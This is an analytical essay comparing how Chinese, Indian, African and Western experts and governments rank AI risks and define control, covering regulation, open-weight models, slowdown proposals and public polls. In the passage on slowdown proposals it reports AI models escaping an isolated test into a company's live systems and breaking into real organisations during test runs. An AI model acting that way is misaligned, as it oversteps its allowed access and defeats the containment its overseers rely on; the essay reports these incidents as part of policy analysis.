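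Other Chinese scholars reject the comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University argue in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025) that it hides differences in how the two technologies work and do damage. They say it also reduces world politics to a contest between two superpowers, leaving out everyone else. They still want global cooperation on AI safety, but on a model that fits AI better.

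### India: harms that foreign tests miss

The AI Governance Guidelines that India's IT ministry published in November 2025 name six kinds of risk, without ranking them: malicious use, bias and discrimination, failures of transparency, systemic risks, loss of control, and threats to national security. They rely largely on existing laws, give special attention to children and to women targeted by deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), and recommend a national database of AI incidents to show which harms occur in India. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, who led the drafting committee, has also represented India on the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*, so the drafters had probably heard the arguments about loss of control, even though the guidelines give it little space.

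India's AI Safety Institute, announced in January 2025, works through universities and other partners. It is meant to develop tools and tests suited to Indian languages and social conditions. Projects under the same government programme aim to reduce bias, detect deepfakes, protect privacy and make models forget particular data. Universities can study these problems without a frontier model of their own.

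Indian experts don't want to borrow foreign fairness tests unchanged, partly because those tests can miss caste discrimination. Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 36 researchers and activists for *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021). They concluded that Western methods for making algorithms fair rest on assumptions that often fail in India, including that the data represent the population reasonably well. Many Indians were offline or shared a phone, so the data left them out or combined their activity with their relatives'. A lender could also test its software for bias by sex and race, find none, and still reject applicants because their surname or address indicates their caste.

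Fraud and jobs get more political attention. Indian criminals use cloned voices and fake videos to extract money, and in February 2026 the government tightened its rules on labelling and removing AI-generated content. India, like China, adopted binding rules early for content that people can see. India's planners expect the country to lose many technology-services jobs if it does little, and African researchers make a similar forecast. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) expect companies in rich countries to automate IT and telephone work they now send to poorer ones.

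### Africa: what governments and researchers write about

Three recent papers describe African priorities, but they measure different things. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) list African cases under the categories of malicious use, malfunction and systemic harm, which they took from the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. They did not ask anyone to rank the risks.

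Segun and colleagues' examples of malicious use include altered audio clips during Kenya's 2022 election, voice-cloning scams against users of mobile money in Ghana, and police use of facial recognition in Uganda. They count it as a malfunction when models trained on Western data perform badly elsewhere. The systemic harms they list include lost call-centre work, water shortages near data centres and discarded electronics. They also treat dependence on American and Chinese companies as a safety risk, much as TC260 treats foreign control of chips.

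Some of these cases are weak evidence about AI. Attacks on health workers during the 2018 Ebola outbreak came before today's chatbots, and the 15,000 tons of electronic waste at a dump in Accra includes every kind of device. The paper is a better record of what worries African specialists than of how much harm AI has done.

Segun and colleagues also measured official activity, using an index of 138 countries that records government frameworks, government actions and work by non-state groups on safety, accuracy and reliability. Only 11 of the 41 African countries assessed had any of the three, and only Kenya had them all. The researchers recommend an African AI safety institute, tests in more than 25 African languages and an annual forum under the African Union.

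Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches, press releases and statements that ten states and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026, as well as the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union. They coded each document by hand for its tone and its emphasis on development and safety.

All 14 strategies put a high emphasis on development. On safety, Iluobe and Selvan rated Nigeria and Morocco high, five others (including the African Union) medium to high, South Africa medium, and the remaining six low. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, but its speeches scored low, and the prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, is quoted as saying, "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

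When governments discussed risks, they mostly focused on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs, which Iluobe and Selvan call "proximate" risks. Their other category, "structural" risks, covers the concentration of power, weaker democratic accountability, and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people. They conclude that existing policies do not seem to address structural risks at all.

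That conclusion is too strong for their evidence. They report that Kenya's strategy discusses data colonialism and the power of technology platforms, both of which are about concentrated power and dependence. The category also combines two very different concerns, since a minister may worry a lot about Google's market power but not at all about a machine that resists being switched off. The finding that African governments rarely discuss the second concern is better supported, although the sample is small and excludes some documents because of their language.

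The third paper, *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (Aryee, Davies and colleagues, 2025), covers AI education and skills and has little to do with risk. It reports 156 survey responses from five countries. Nearly 58 per cent came from Ghana, with only about eight from Kenya and six from Zambia. Respondents generally agreed that AI would shape their field within ten years, but students scored only 0.98 out of 4 for taking part in AI activities. The survey cannot show which harms Africans fear most, though it suggests that few people get the training they would need to study those harms.

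### Why weak institutions make the same hazard worse

Segun and colleagues acknowledge that fewer Africans use AI, but argue that the harm may still be greater because societies have less protection. Specialists in natural disasters use a similar idea:

harm = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

If a fifth of voters in one country hear a fake recording of a candidate, and 60 per cent of those have no trusted source that corrects it, 12 per cent of voters stay misled. If half the voters in another country hear it, but only 10 per cent of them lack such a source, 5 per cent stay misled. The recording does more harm in the first country, though a much smaller share of voters heard it. Segun and colleagues give distance from government as one reason for this vulnerability, since rural communities may never hear an official correction.

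Abungu and colleagues extend the argument to future systems that match or surpass people at economically valuable tasks, which they predicted in 2024 would arrive within five to ten years. They list weak states, reliance on cheap labour for exports, recurring wars and high trust in technology as vulnerabilities that such systems would worsen. A government with weak courts, for example, could use better surveillance to stay in power for decades. African countries had around 31 armed conflicts involving a state in 2020, and cheaper autonomous weapons could spread to many of these kinds of conflicts.

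The argument has limits. A country with little automated infrastructure has less for a faulty AI system to break, and this low exposure can outweigh high vulnerability. Many of the remedies, such as honest courts and trusted broadcasters, are not specific to AI. Extinction would be equally bad everywhere, so weak institutions give Africans no special reason to fear it.

Abungu and colleagues include extinction anyway, as the last of six dangers, because developers have no foolproof way to make advanced models act on good values. They want poorer countries to act now, while companies are still deciding what to build. New technology reaches these countries whether or not they have prepared. In Myanmar, internet access rose from under 1 per cent of people in 2011 to about 44 per cent in 2020, and hate speech spread with it.

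Iluobe and Selvan argue that the most important AI risks for Africa have already arrived and that dependence on foreign systems is growing. They are answering the common objection that safety is a luxury for countries that still lack schools, clinics and electricity. Their argument is a good reason to act on disinformation and surveillance, but a weaker one for a finance minister to spend money on preventing misaligned superintelligence. That spending would also need an argument about how likely the risk is and what one African state could change.

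### The West: loss of control or normal technology

In 2023 testimony to the US Senate, quoted by Wasil and Durgin, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio summarized the argument that humans could lose control of AI. A developer could give an AI system a goal that implies keeping itself running, which would work like a wish to survive. If the goal were slightly wrong and the system were powerful enough to exploit the error, the results could be severe. Bengio said humanity might have only a few chances to get this right with superhuman AI, so waiting for accidents and then fixing the cause would be too risky. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also told senators that a sufficiently powerful system without safeguards might threaten humanity as a whole.

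This view has shaped company policies and European rules. The developer's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), on METR's website, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, list the same four main risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

Organizations do not always treat the risks they list equally. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, and most of these thresholds form part of the company's criteria for accepting a risk. Its thresholds for misalignment are "exploratory" and have no explicit acceptance criteria. Google and CAICT both acknowledge loss of control, but neither treats it as a risk that people already know how to measure.

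Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University set out the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that companies must turn new methods into products and people must reorganise their work around those products, which takes decades and gives society time to respond. They also think people can control capable systems through audits, monitoring and limited permissions, even if nobody solves alignment completely.

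Narayanan and Kapoor put bias, job losses, inequality, surveillance and damage to democracy ahead of an AI takeover. Their list looks much like Segun and colleagues' list, apart from the environmental risks. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted actors would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

The two views disagree most about how much time there will be. The mathematical proofs AI produced in 2026 do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's abilities to advance faster than its everyday use. Automated AI research is harder to reconcile with their view, because a laboratory that uses its own models to improve the next generation does not have to wait for hospitals or banks to adopt AI.

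Both views have influential supporters. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, shares Bengio's fears. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award with them, has long dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence. Members of Congress from both parties have called for work on catastrophic misuse, but Vice-President JD Vance told the 2025 Paris summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

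Other critics accept that AI can do grave harm but object to which victims researchers usually consider. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that the AI safety literature has a "complete absence" of attempts to address anti-Black racism, and argues that a field that ignores this racism cannot protect everyone from catastrophe.

### Is catastrophic risk a Western concern?

| Source | Most prominent risks | Treatment of loss of control |
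|---|---|---|
| TC260, 2024 | Model flaws, data, content, cyberattacks | Last of 26 risks, unranked |
| CAICT, 2025 | Severe harms already present | Medium-low priority |
| Indian guidelines, 2025 | Six categories, unranked | One of the six |
| African strategies and speeches in Iluobe and Selvan | Disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity, jobs | Little or no attention |
| *Safety Security Framework*, 2025 | Cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation | One of four main risks |
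| Google | Misuse of dangerous abilities | Exploratory thresholds |

Official African documents support the claim most strongly, and China's binding rules and the Indian institute's projects also support it. But some experts outside the West also believe in the danger. In the large surveys of AI researchers, those educated in Asia thought extinction at least as likely as those educated in the West did. Chinese scientists have also joined Western colleagues in public warnings. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University were among the main signatories of a 2024 statement that unsafe AI may pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes".

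African researchers wrote early about the risk from highly capable, misaligned AI. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) describe concern about this risk as increasingly well-grounded and consider what countries of the Global South could contribute to governing such AI. Meanwhile, few of the mostly Western researchers in the University College London survey named existential risk as their main worry.

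Some of the apparent disagreement comes from the term "loss of control", which has several meanings. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) finds that the term has no established definition in Chinese writing on AI. It distinguishes cases where a system stops following rules or human wishes from cases where people lose the ability to manage it. TC260's first framework uses the term for ordinary breakdowns caused by misuse or attack, and the second also applies it to knowledge about weapons. Segun and colleagues include it in the heading of a discussion of armed groups that might hijack military AI. Counting mentions of "loss of control" in these documents would therefore greatly overstate how much they agree.

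China and the West differ mainly in which risks they put first, and different expectations about timing explain part of the gap. Chinese officials acknowledge the danger, but they regulate content and test for nearer problems first. There is too little evidence about what experts in India and Africa believe to give a firm answer. Surveys have reached few researchers there, and a strategy that omits extinction doesn't show that anyone thought it impossible, since it may have seemed irrelevant to a budget for farming and health.

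Time and money are bigger constraints in Africa than in China. Segun and colleagues point out that African groups lack the compute to run complex automated evaluations of frontier models, a core task of safety institutes elsewhere. Kenya is the only African country in the international network of such institutes. Several Africans who write about catastrophic risk, including Cecil Abungu at Cambridge and Sumaya Nur Adan at Oxford, have posts at Western universities.

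Abungu and Adan also helped write *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, which had Canadian and British public funding but gives most of its space to elections, fraud, jobs and dependence on foreign companies. That focus counts against reading their posts as a sign that Western institutions have exported their own fears along with their money.

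## Who should control AI, and what control means

Calls to keep AI under control can mean three things. *Human control* is people's ability to correct or stop an AI system. *State authority* is a government's power over the companies that develop AI and over what their models may produce. *Technological sovereignty* is a country's ability to build, run and govern AI without depending on foreign firms or states.

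The US order of June 2026, after which Anthropic switched off two models worldwide, showed that one kind of control over AI can exist without another. People could easily stop the systems, and the American government plainly had authority over the developer, but users in Brussels and Bengaluru lost tools that their own governments could not restore. An engineer in San Francisco and an official in Delhi could both call for AI "under control", although the engineer wants a reliable way to shut systems down and the official doesn't want Washington to have that power.

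Real statements differ in the same way. OpenAI wants powerful systems to be "aligned with human intent, and subject to human control". South Africa's deputy president, Paul Mashatile, wants Africa to build and export its own AI instead of only consuming technology (Patel, 2026, *Africa risks being left behind in AI race, warns Mashatile*). Either demand could be met without the other, because Africa could build a model that its operators could not control, or rely on a perfectly obedient model owned entirely by a Californian company.

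### What *anquan* means

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. In English, safety usually means protection from accidents, and security means protection from enemies. A model that recommends the wrong dose of a drug is unsafe, while a company that lets a spy copy its model has a security problem. A Chinese official can use *anquan* for both, so a translator has to choose between the two English words.

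Whether *anquan* is translated as "safety" or "security" affects how foreigners judge Chinese policy. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes the head of China's Ministry of State Security as calling for a system to manage "AI security risks". "Security" is a natural translation given his job, but the original word was almost certainly *anquan*, so "AI safety risks" would be equally correct. That version might lead a Western reader to think he shares the concerns of AI safety researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. A reader could just as easily make the opposite mistake and miss that a framework with "safety" in its English title also covers political content.

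Translation into Chinese can also lose information. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to signal more attention to crime and national security. Both names have the same natural translation in Chinese, so someone reading in Chinese could miss the change.

The Chinese leadership's doctrine of comprehensive national security, which covers politics, the economy and technology as well as defence, influences Chinese policy more than the breadth of the word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security". German *Sicherheit* and Hindi *suraksha* are about as broad, and neither Germany nor India regulates chatbots as China does.

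The Chinese word for "controllable", *kekong*, is ambiguous too. At the Politburo's study session on AI in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable", which suggests human control or state authority. He also called for "independent and controllable" hardware and software, which in Chinese technology policy means a supply chain that foreigners can't cut off. An English translation that uses "controllable" both times is accurate, but it doesn't show this difference in meaning.

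### China: what reaches the public

China's binding rules mostly establish state authority. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration if they offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that can influence opinion. The rules prohibit content that incites subversion or undermines national unity. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated material with both a notice users can see and a hidden one in the file's data.

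In 2024 TC260, the standards committee, set numerical tests for whether companies meet the content rules. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The second limit stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse to discuss anything about China.

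These rules exempt models that a company or institute develops but does not offer to the public. A laboratory could therefore use a powerful unreleased model to automate its own research without registering the model. Such internal use is one of the situations in which Western safety researchers most fear a loss of human control.

Chinese official language on human control is stronger than China's rules. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose aims conflict with what people want, and that humanity might not survive. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. The article shows that the subject is respectable within the Party, but it is weaker evidence that new rules will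 follow, since some readers take it as the journal's own view and it does not call for slowing AI development.

### India: existing law and shared infrastructure

Indian policy puts sovereignty first and state authority second. The government has so far relied on laws written for other purposes. It told Business Standard (*Why India needs to keep its AI push going*, 2026) that companies must already report AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and that it is tightening the rules on how soon they must report and what the reports must include.

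Indian officials prefer what they call "techno-legal" enforcement, in which software applies the rule. For example, the system that holds a bank customer's records could release them only after it finds the customer's digital consent, rather than leaving a regulator to fine the bank for sharing them without permission. India's account aggregator network for financial data works roughly this way. This method costs little to enforce across a billion people, but it suits rules with a yes-or-no answer. Software can't as easily check whether a model gives lower-caste patients worse advice.

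The consent network is an example of *digital public infrastructure*, meaning shared systems, often run or sponsored by the state, on which private firms build their own services. India's digital identity and instant payment systems are the best-known examples. This model lets a government set the rules of a market without owning the companies in it. IANS's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026) describes India offering the model, along with shared compute and open datasets, to other countries of the Global South.

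India's sovereignty is limited by its compute. Business Standard reports that the IndiaAI Mission is supporting 20 domestic model projects, the largest language models among them including one with 105 billion parameters from the company Sarvam. By July 2026 the Mission had allocated 9.3 million hours of chip time. If every hour were on an Nvidia H100, a powerful chip from 2022, running at about 40 per cent of its peak speed, the total would be

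9.3 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. By a generous estimate, the Mission had given all its projects combined about enough compute to train one such model. Most of the chips are American designs, so the US government could restrict future supplies.

India may soon regulate AI more directly. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month, covering AI safety and harm to users. He singled out deepfakes as a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society", according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). The ministry missed its deadline, and Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026)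 linked the delay to worldwide concern about AI and encryption. The day before, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. India doesn't build frontier models, but its officials are already changing their plans because of what those models can do.

### Africa: data, languages, labour and clouds

In Africa, sovereignty is more prominent in debate than in law. The African Union's AI strategy does not bind member states. National data protection laws, such as Kenya's of 2019 and Nigeria's of 2023, bind companies but protect information about individuals, so they offer little help when a foreign company trains a speech model on a community's folk tales and radio broadcasts and then sells the model to that community.

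Including African languages in AI models matters for control as well as convenience. Adegoke (2026) reports in *AI's uncertain opportunity for Africa* that the absence of these languages from large models has become a major concern for policymakers and technology leaders. If they solve this by giving recordings of the languages to an American lab, more Africans will be able to use AI, but the continent will be no less dependent on foreign companies.

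Africans already help to build foreign models, often on poor terms. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Nairobi had labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI for less than $2 an hour. In *The stories shaping Africa's AI future* (Africa Is a Country, 2026), the scholars Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh and Scott Timcke describe an "anti-colonial" view in which Africa is not late to AI, because it already supplies minerals, data and labour, while foreigners own the results.

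Nyamnjoh and Timcke also criticize sovereignty as a remedy. South Africa has a national policy on data and cloud computing, but a state can declare authority over its data and still depend on foreign cloud services, imported models and consultants. They add that advocates of sovereignty too easily assume that the state will act for its citizens. This is a serious objection in countries where governments use AI to watch their critics, because a locally owned surveillance system increases the country's sovereignty but also the danger to dissidents.

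### Two Western regimes

The EU's AI Act comes closest to writing human control into law. For "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, it requires that a person be able to intervene or stop the system, for instance with a stop button. But the EU has postponed this duty, along with others, from August 2026 to December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

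The EU's duties on general-purpose models took effect earlier, in August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms* reports the Commission's position that companies must prove compliance to operate in Europe. This requirement gives the Commission power over sales in Europe. Like the Chinese registration rules, it gives much less power over a model that an American laboratory trains and uses only at home.

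The American federal government has been reluctant to regulate AI developers, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. But California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and New York passed a similar one that December. Trump's officials may be changing their minds. Dario Amodei wrote in July 2026 that they had moved towards mandatory safety testing in recent months.

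Washington uses its authority much more freely against foreigners than at home, above all through export controls on chips. Anthropic argued in an essay on American leadership that closing loopholes in these controls could "lock in a 12-24 month lead", and that such a lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. A Chinese official would read this as a plan to limit China's sovereignty and offer cooperation afterwards.

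### Open-weight models

Open-weight models create a conflict between human control and sovereignty. The table compares a model that people use through a foreign company's service with one they have downloaded to machines in their own country.

| | Foreign service | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developer correct or withdraw it? | Yes | No |
| Can the user's government enforce its own rules? | Mainly by pressing the foreign company | By regulating users and data centres at home |
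| Can a foreign state cut off access? | Yes | Not to this copy, but it can restrict chips and new versions |

Amodei made the case for caution about open-weight models in a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website. Developers cannot easily apply guardrails to these models or monitor how people use them, and cannot withdraw a model once they have released it. In his main example, from biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years. If so, giving everyone the same model would favour the attacker.

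Amodei nevertheless opposes a ban on open-weight models, and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Many technology companies had just signed a letter defending open weights, and Amodei rejected its claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit from limits on free competitors, which is a reason to check his argument. But the claim that nobody can recall a downloaded model doesn't depend on his motives. It is still uncertain how much additional harm a particular model would do, and pre-release testing could answer part of that.

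There is little time for such precautions. Open-weight models are a few months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, according to UK AI Security Institute research reported by The Decoder. A dangerous hacking skill that appears in a closed American model may therefore appear in a downloadable one before hospitals and power companies have fixed their software.

Chinese leaders have made open models part of their foreign policy. Castillo and Chan report that Xi has presented China as a pioneer of an open-source AI community and called for a governance framework among countries of the Global South. This policy appeals to governments that watched Washington switch off an American model. It also benefits China, because developers who build on Chinese models tend to stay with them. Some Chinese specialists are worried about open models, and TC260 warns in its own framework that criminals could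 retrain them.

For Indian and African developers, the practical advantage of open weights is that they can change the model. A university in Addis Ababa can train a downloaded model further on Amharic recordings without asking its maker's permission or sending the recordings abroad. This makes the university less dependent on foreign companies, but it still needs chips or rented cloud computing, and it gets the next version only if a foreign company chooses to release it. Open weights also make regulation harder for small states. A regulator can press a foreign company to fix a fault in a model the company hosts, but must find every local copy of a downloaded one.

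### Proposals to slow or cap progress

A slowdown makes AI improve more slowly, while a cap sets a level that AI may not pass. American companies proposed both in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging rival laboratories to improve their AI's capabilities more slowly. He also asked for outside evaluators based inside the companies and an exemption from competition law so that laboratories could coordinate, according to *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026).

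Recent accidents lent some support to the essay's argument. MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, recounts that OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had broken into real organisations. At that rate, about one in 47,000, a company running a million such tests would expect about 21 break-ins.

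Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported Amodei, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that competition already gives laboratories a reason to build safely. More than 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace development. Critics quoted by The AI Daily Brief said the industry was asking the government to stop work that the companies could stop themselves.

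In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable model to improve safety and security, and later said the pause had hurt it competitively. On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to 新智元's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026).

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Laboratories would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their main reason, that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Their concern is human control, since a system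 could pursue its users' goals and still act in ways that nobody can check.

### Measuring a cap

A cap needs a measurement, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested *perplexity* a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), in which the model gave each actual token xᵢ the probability p(xᵢ) after reading the ones before it,

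perplexity = exp( −[ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂) + … + ln p(x_N)] / N )

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor scores 1.

新智元 reports 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for an unreleased model. Ordinary perplexity can't fall below 1, so these figures must be on another scale, perhaps its logarithm. On OpenAI's scale, the improvement in 2026 was larger than in the previous three years combined.

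A laboratory could get round a cap on perplexity by using reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. This can make the model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A cap based on perplexity alone would therefore miss some dangerous gains, and might push laboratories towards this kind of training.

Another problem with an international cap is that the score depends on which texts the testers use. A model could be over the limit in English and far below it in Swahili, so whoever chose the texts would partly decide whose models were legal.

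### Responses from governments and experts

The European Commission supported a slowdown within days of Amodei's essay. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the European Parliament on 16 September that leading chief executives had said "it is time to slow down with regard to self-recursive models", meaning AI that improves itself. She offered to bring the laboratories together but gave no date. Her argument relied on the companies' judgement, which is odd for a regulator with powers of its own. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, notes that European law already contained much of what Amodei was asking for.

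Trump was unpersuaded and replied that "whoever wins AI, wins". The West therefore has no common position. By 20 November Trump was more open to limits and said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but neither government has explained what kind of control these would provide.

Chinese officials objected mainly to the restrictions on China that Amodei proposed alongside the slowdown. In the same essay, he asked Washington not to sell advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to China. He also wanted action against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Castillo and Chan quote Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who asks what cooperation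 on frontier safety would look like if America also restricts China's access to compute.

Removing the chip controls would probably not be enough to persuade every Chinese expert to support a slowdown. On 2 December Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee for AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, reports Gao's view that regulation should make AI trustworthy, not hold the technology back. International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) describes other Chinese researchers as preferring targeted safeguards. The disagreement is about method, and Gao's objection would apply even to a slowdown that treated China and the US equally.

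India's IT ministry sees no reason to pause AI development because the country is not at the frontier. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) think it is more urgent for India to adopt AI more widely and manage the consequences. MK disagrees, and criticises the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, because in New Delhi they discussed access to AI but ignored its developers' warnings. He proposes a temporary pause that outsiders could verify, with independent evaluators inside the laboratories and thresholds that governments agree on.

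The clearest African response came from South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, who said at the same BRICS meeting that leaders must listen to developers who warn of systems that people may find difficult to control. allAfrica's *Ramaphosa Urges Caution On AI Advancements, Echoing Developers* (2026) reports that he called for independent scientific evaluation of AI, but not that he endorsed a slowdown. His deputy's appeal for African-built AI came two months later, so one government can want both human control over frontier systems and sovereignty over AI at home. Two speeches by South African leaders are little evidence of what other African governments think.

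### Would a cap preserve today's inequalities?

MK supports a pause but warns that American and Chinese companies must not use it to preserve their lead. A pause that caps capability would let followers close the gap, while one that slows everyone equally would lengthen their delay. Suppose a Chinese company is three months behind the American leader. If the leader stopped and the Chinese company kept its present pace, it would catch up in about three months. If both halved their pace, the Chinese company would need about six months to reach today's American level, and the leader would have advanced beyond it by then.

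Chip controls change this result, because followers can't maintain their pace without compute. The objection would be much stronger if a cap were combined with tighter chip controls or with Anthropic's proposed 12-to-24-month lead.

A cap might give countries without a frontier laboratory, such as India and African states, more time to prepare, but it would not change who owns the data centres, models and profits. Requiring proof that safeguards work could also favour rich companies, since few African institutions can afford the compute for such tests. Some of the industry's testing proposals exempt models well below the frontier. That would remove most of the burden for now, but a developer in Nairobi or Chennai would face it once its models reached the threshold.

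## What explains the differences

Experts in the four communities may disagree because of differences in national wealth, in what they hear about AI, in their place in its supply chain, in how freely they can speak, or in culture. Surveys of AI researchers can't separate these explanations because they reach few people in India and hardly any in Africa. Public opinion polls are a better place to start because they cover many more countries, but they are only indirect evidence about experts.

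### Two polls of 37 countries

In September 2026 the American polling organisations Pew Research Center and Gallup each published a survey of 37 countries. Pew's results seemed pessimistic and Gallup's optimistic.

Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people between February and June. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert and colleagues, 2026) reports pessimism about both jobs and economic inequality. *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news summary from APN, reports that 76 per cent of people in both Australia and South Korea expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, as did 71 per cent in the United States, 61 per cent in Canada and Britain, and 60 per cent in France. Nigeria was the only country where slightly more people expected a gain (27 per cent) than a loss (26 per cent). Calling Nigerians optimistic would overstate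 this result, since the other 47 per cent expected neither or gave no answer.

In all 37 countries, more people expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it. South Koreans were the most likely to expect a wider gap (54 per cent), followed by Australians (52) and Americans (46). Pakistanis were the most hopeful on this question, but only 24 per cent of them expected AI to narrow the gap.

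Pew also asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited. About half were more concerned in Australia, the United States, Brazil and Canada. More people were mainly excited than mainly concerned in Ghana, Nigeria, Israel, South Korea and Bangladesh, though in Bangladesh only 10 per cent were mainly excited. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that 19 per cent of Indians were more concerned than excited in the previous year's Pew survey, compared with 50 per cent of Americans.

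Gallup carried out its survey with Microsoft, which sells AI products. Positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Worry was also high in the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta. Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West" because many people in these countries use AI.

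Neither poll supports the idea that Africans share a single opinion. Egypt is on Gallup's list of exceptions, and Ghana and Nigeria are among the more excited countries in Pew's poll.

### How both polls can be right

Pew and Gallup asked about different things. A nurse in Manchester may expect AI to eliminate jobs and widen inequality, so Pew would count her as a pessimist. If she is also curious about AI and thinks it will improve medicine, her answers to Gallup would be mostly positive.

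Results also depend on how a poll counts people with mixed feelings. *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that across the 37 countries in Pew's survey, the median share of people more concerned than excited was 37 per cent, while the median share who felt both equally was 41 per cent. In a hypothetical country with 37 per cent concerned, 41 per cent mixed and 22 per cent excited, Pew would find more concern than excitement. If another pollster made everyone choose a side and three-quarters of the mixed group chose the positive one, the result would be 53 per cent positive and 47 per cent negative, even though nobody had changed their mind.

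Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) supports this reading, because it found excitement and nervousness almost equally common worldwide, often in the same people. The two polls also cover different countries, and a median across countries gives Malta the same weight as India. The American result is harder to explain this way, since both polls found Americans unusually negative.

### Trust in China, the United States and the EU

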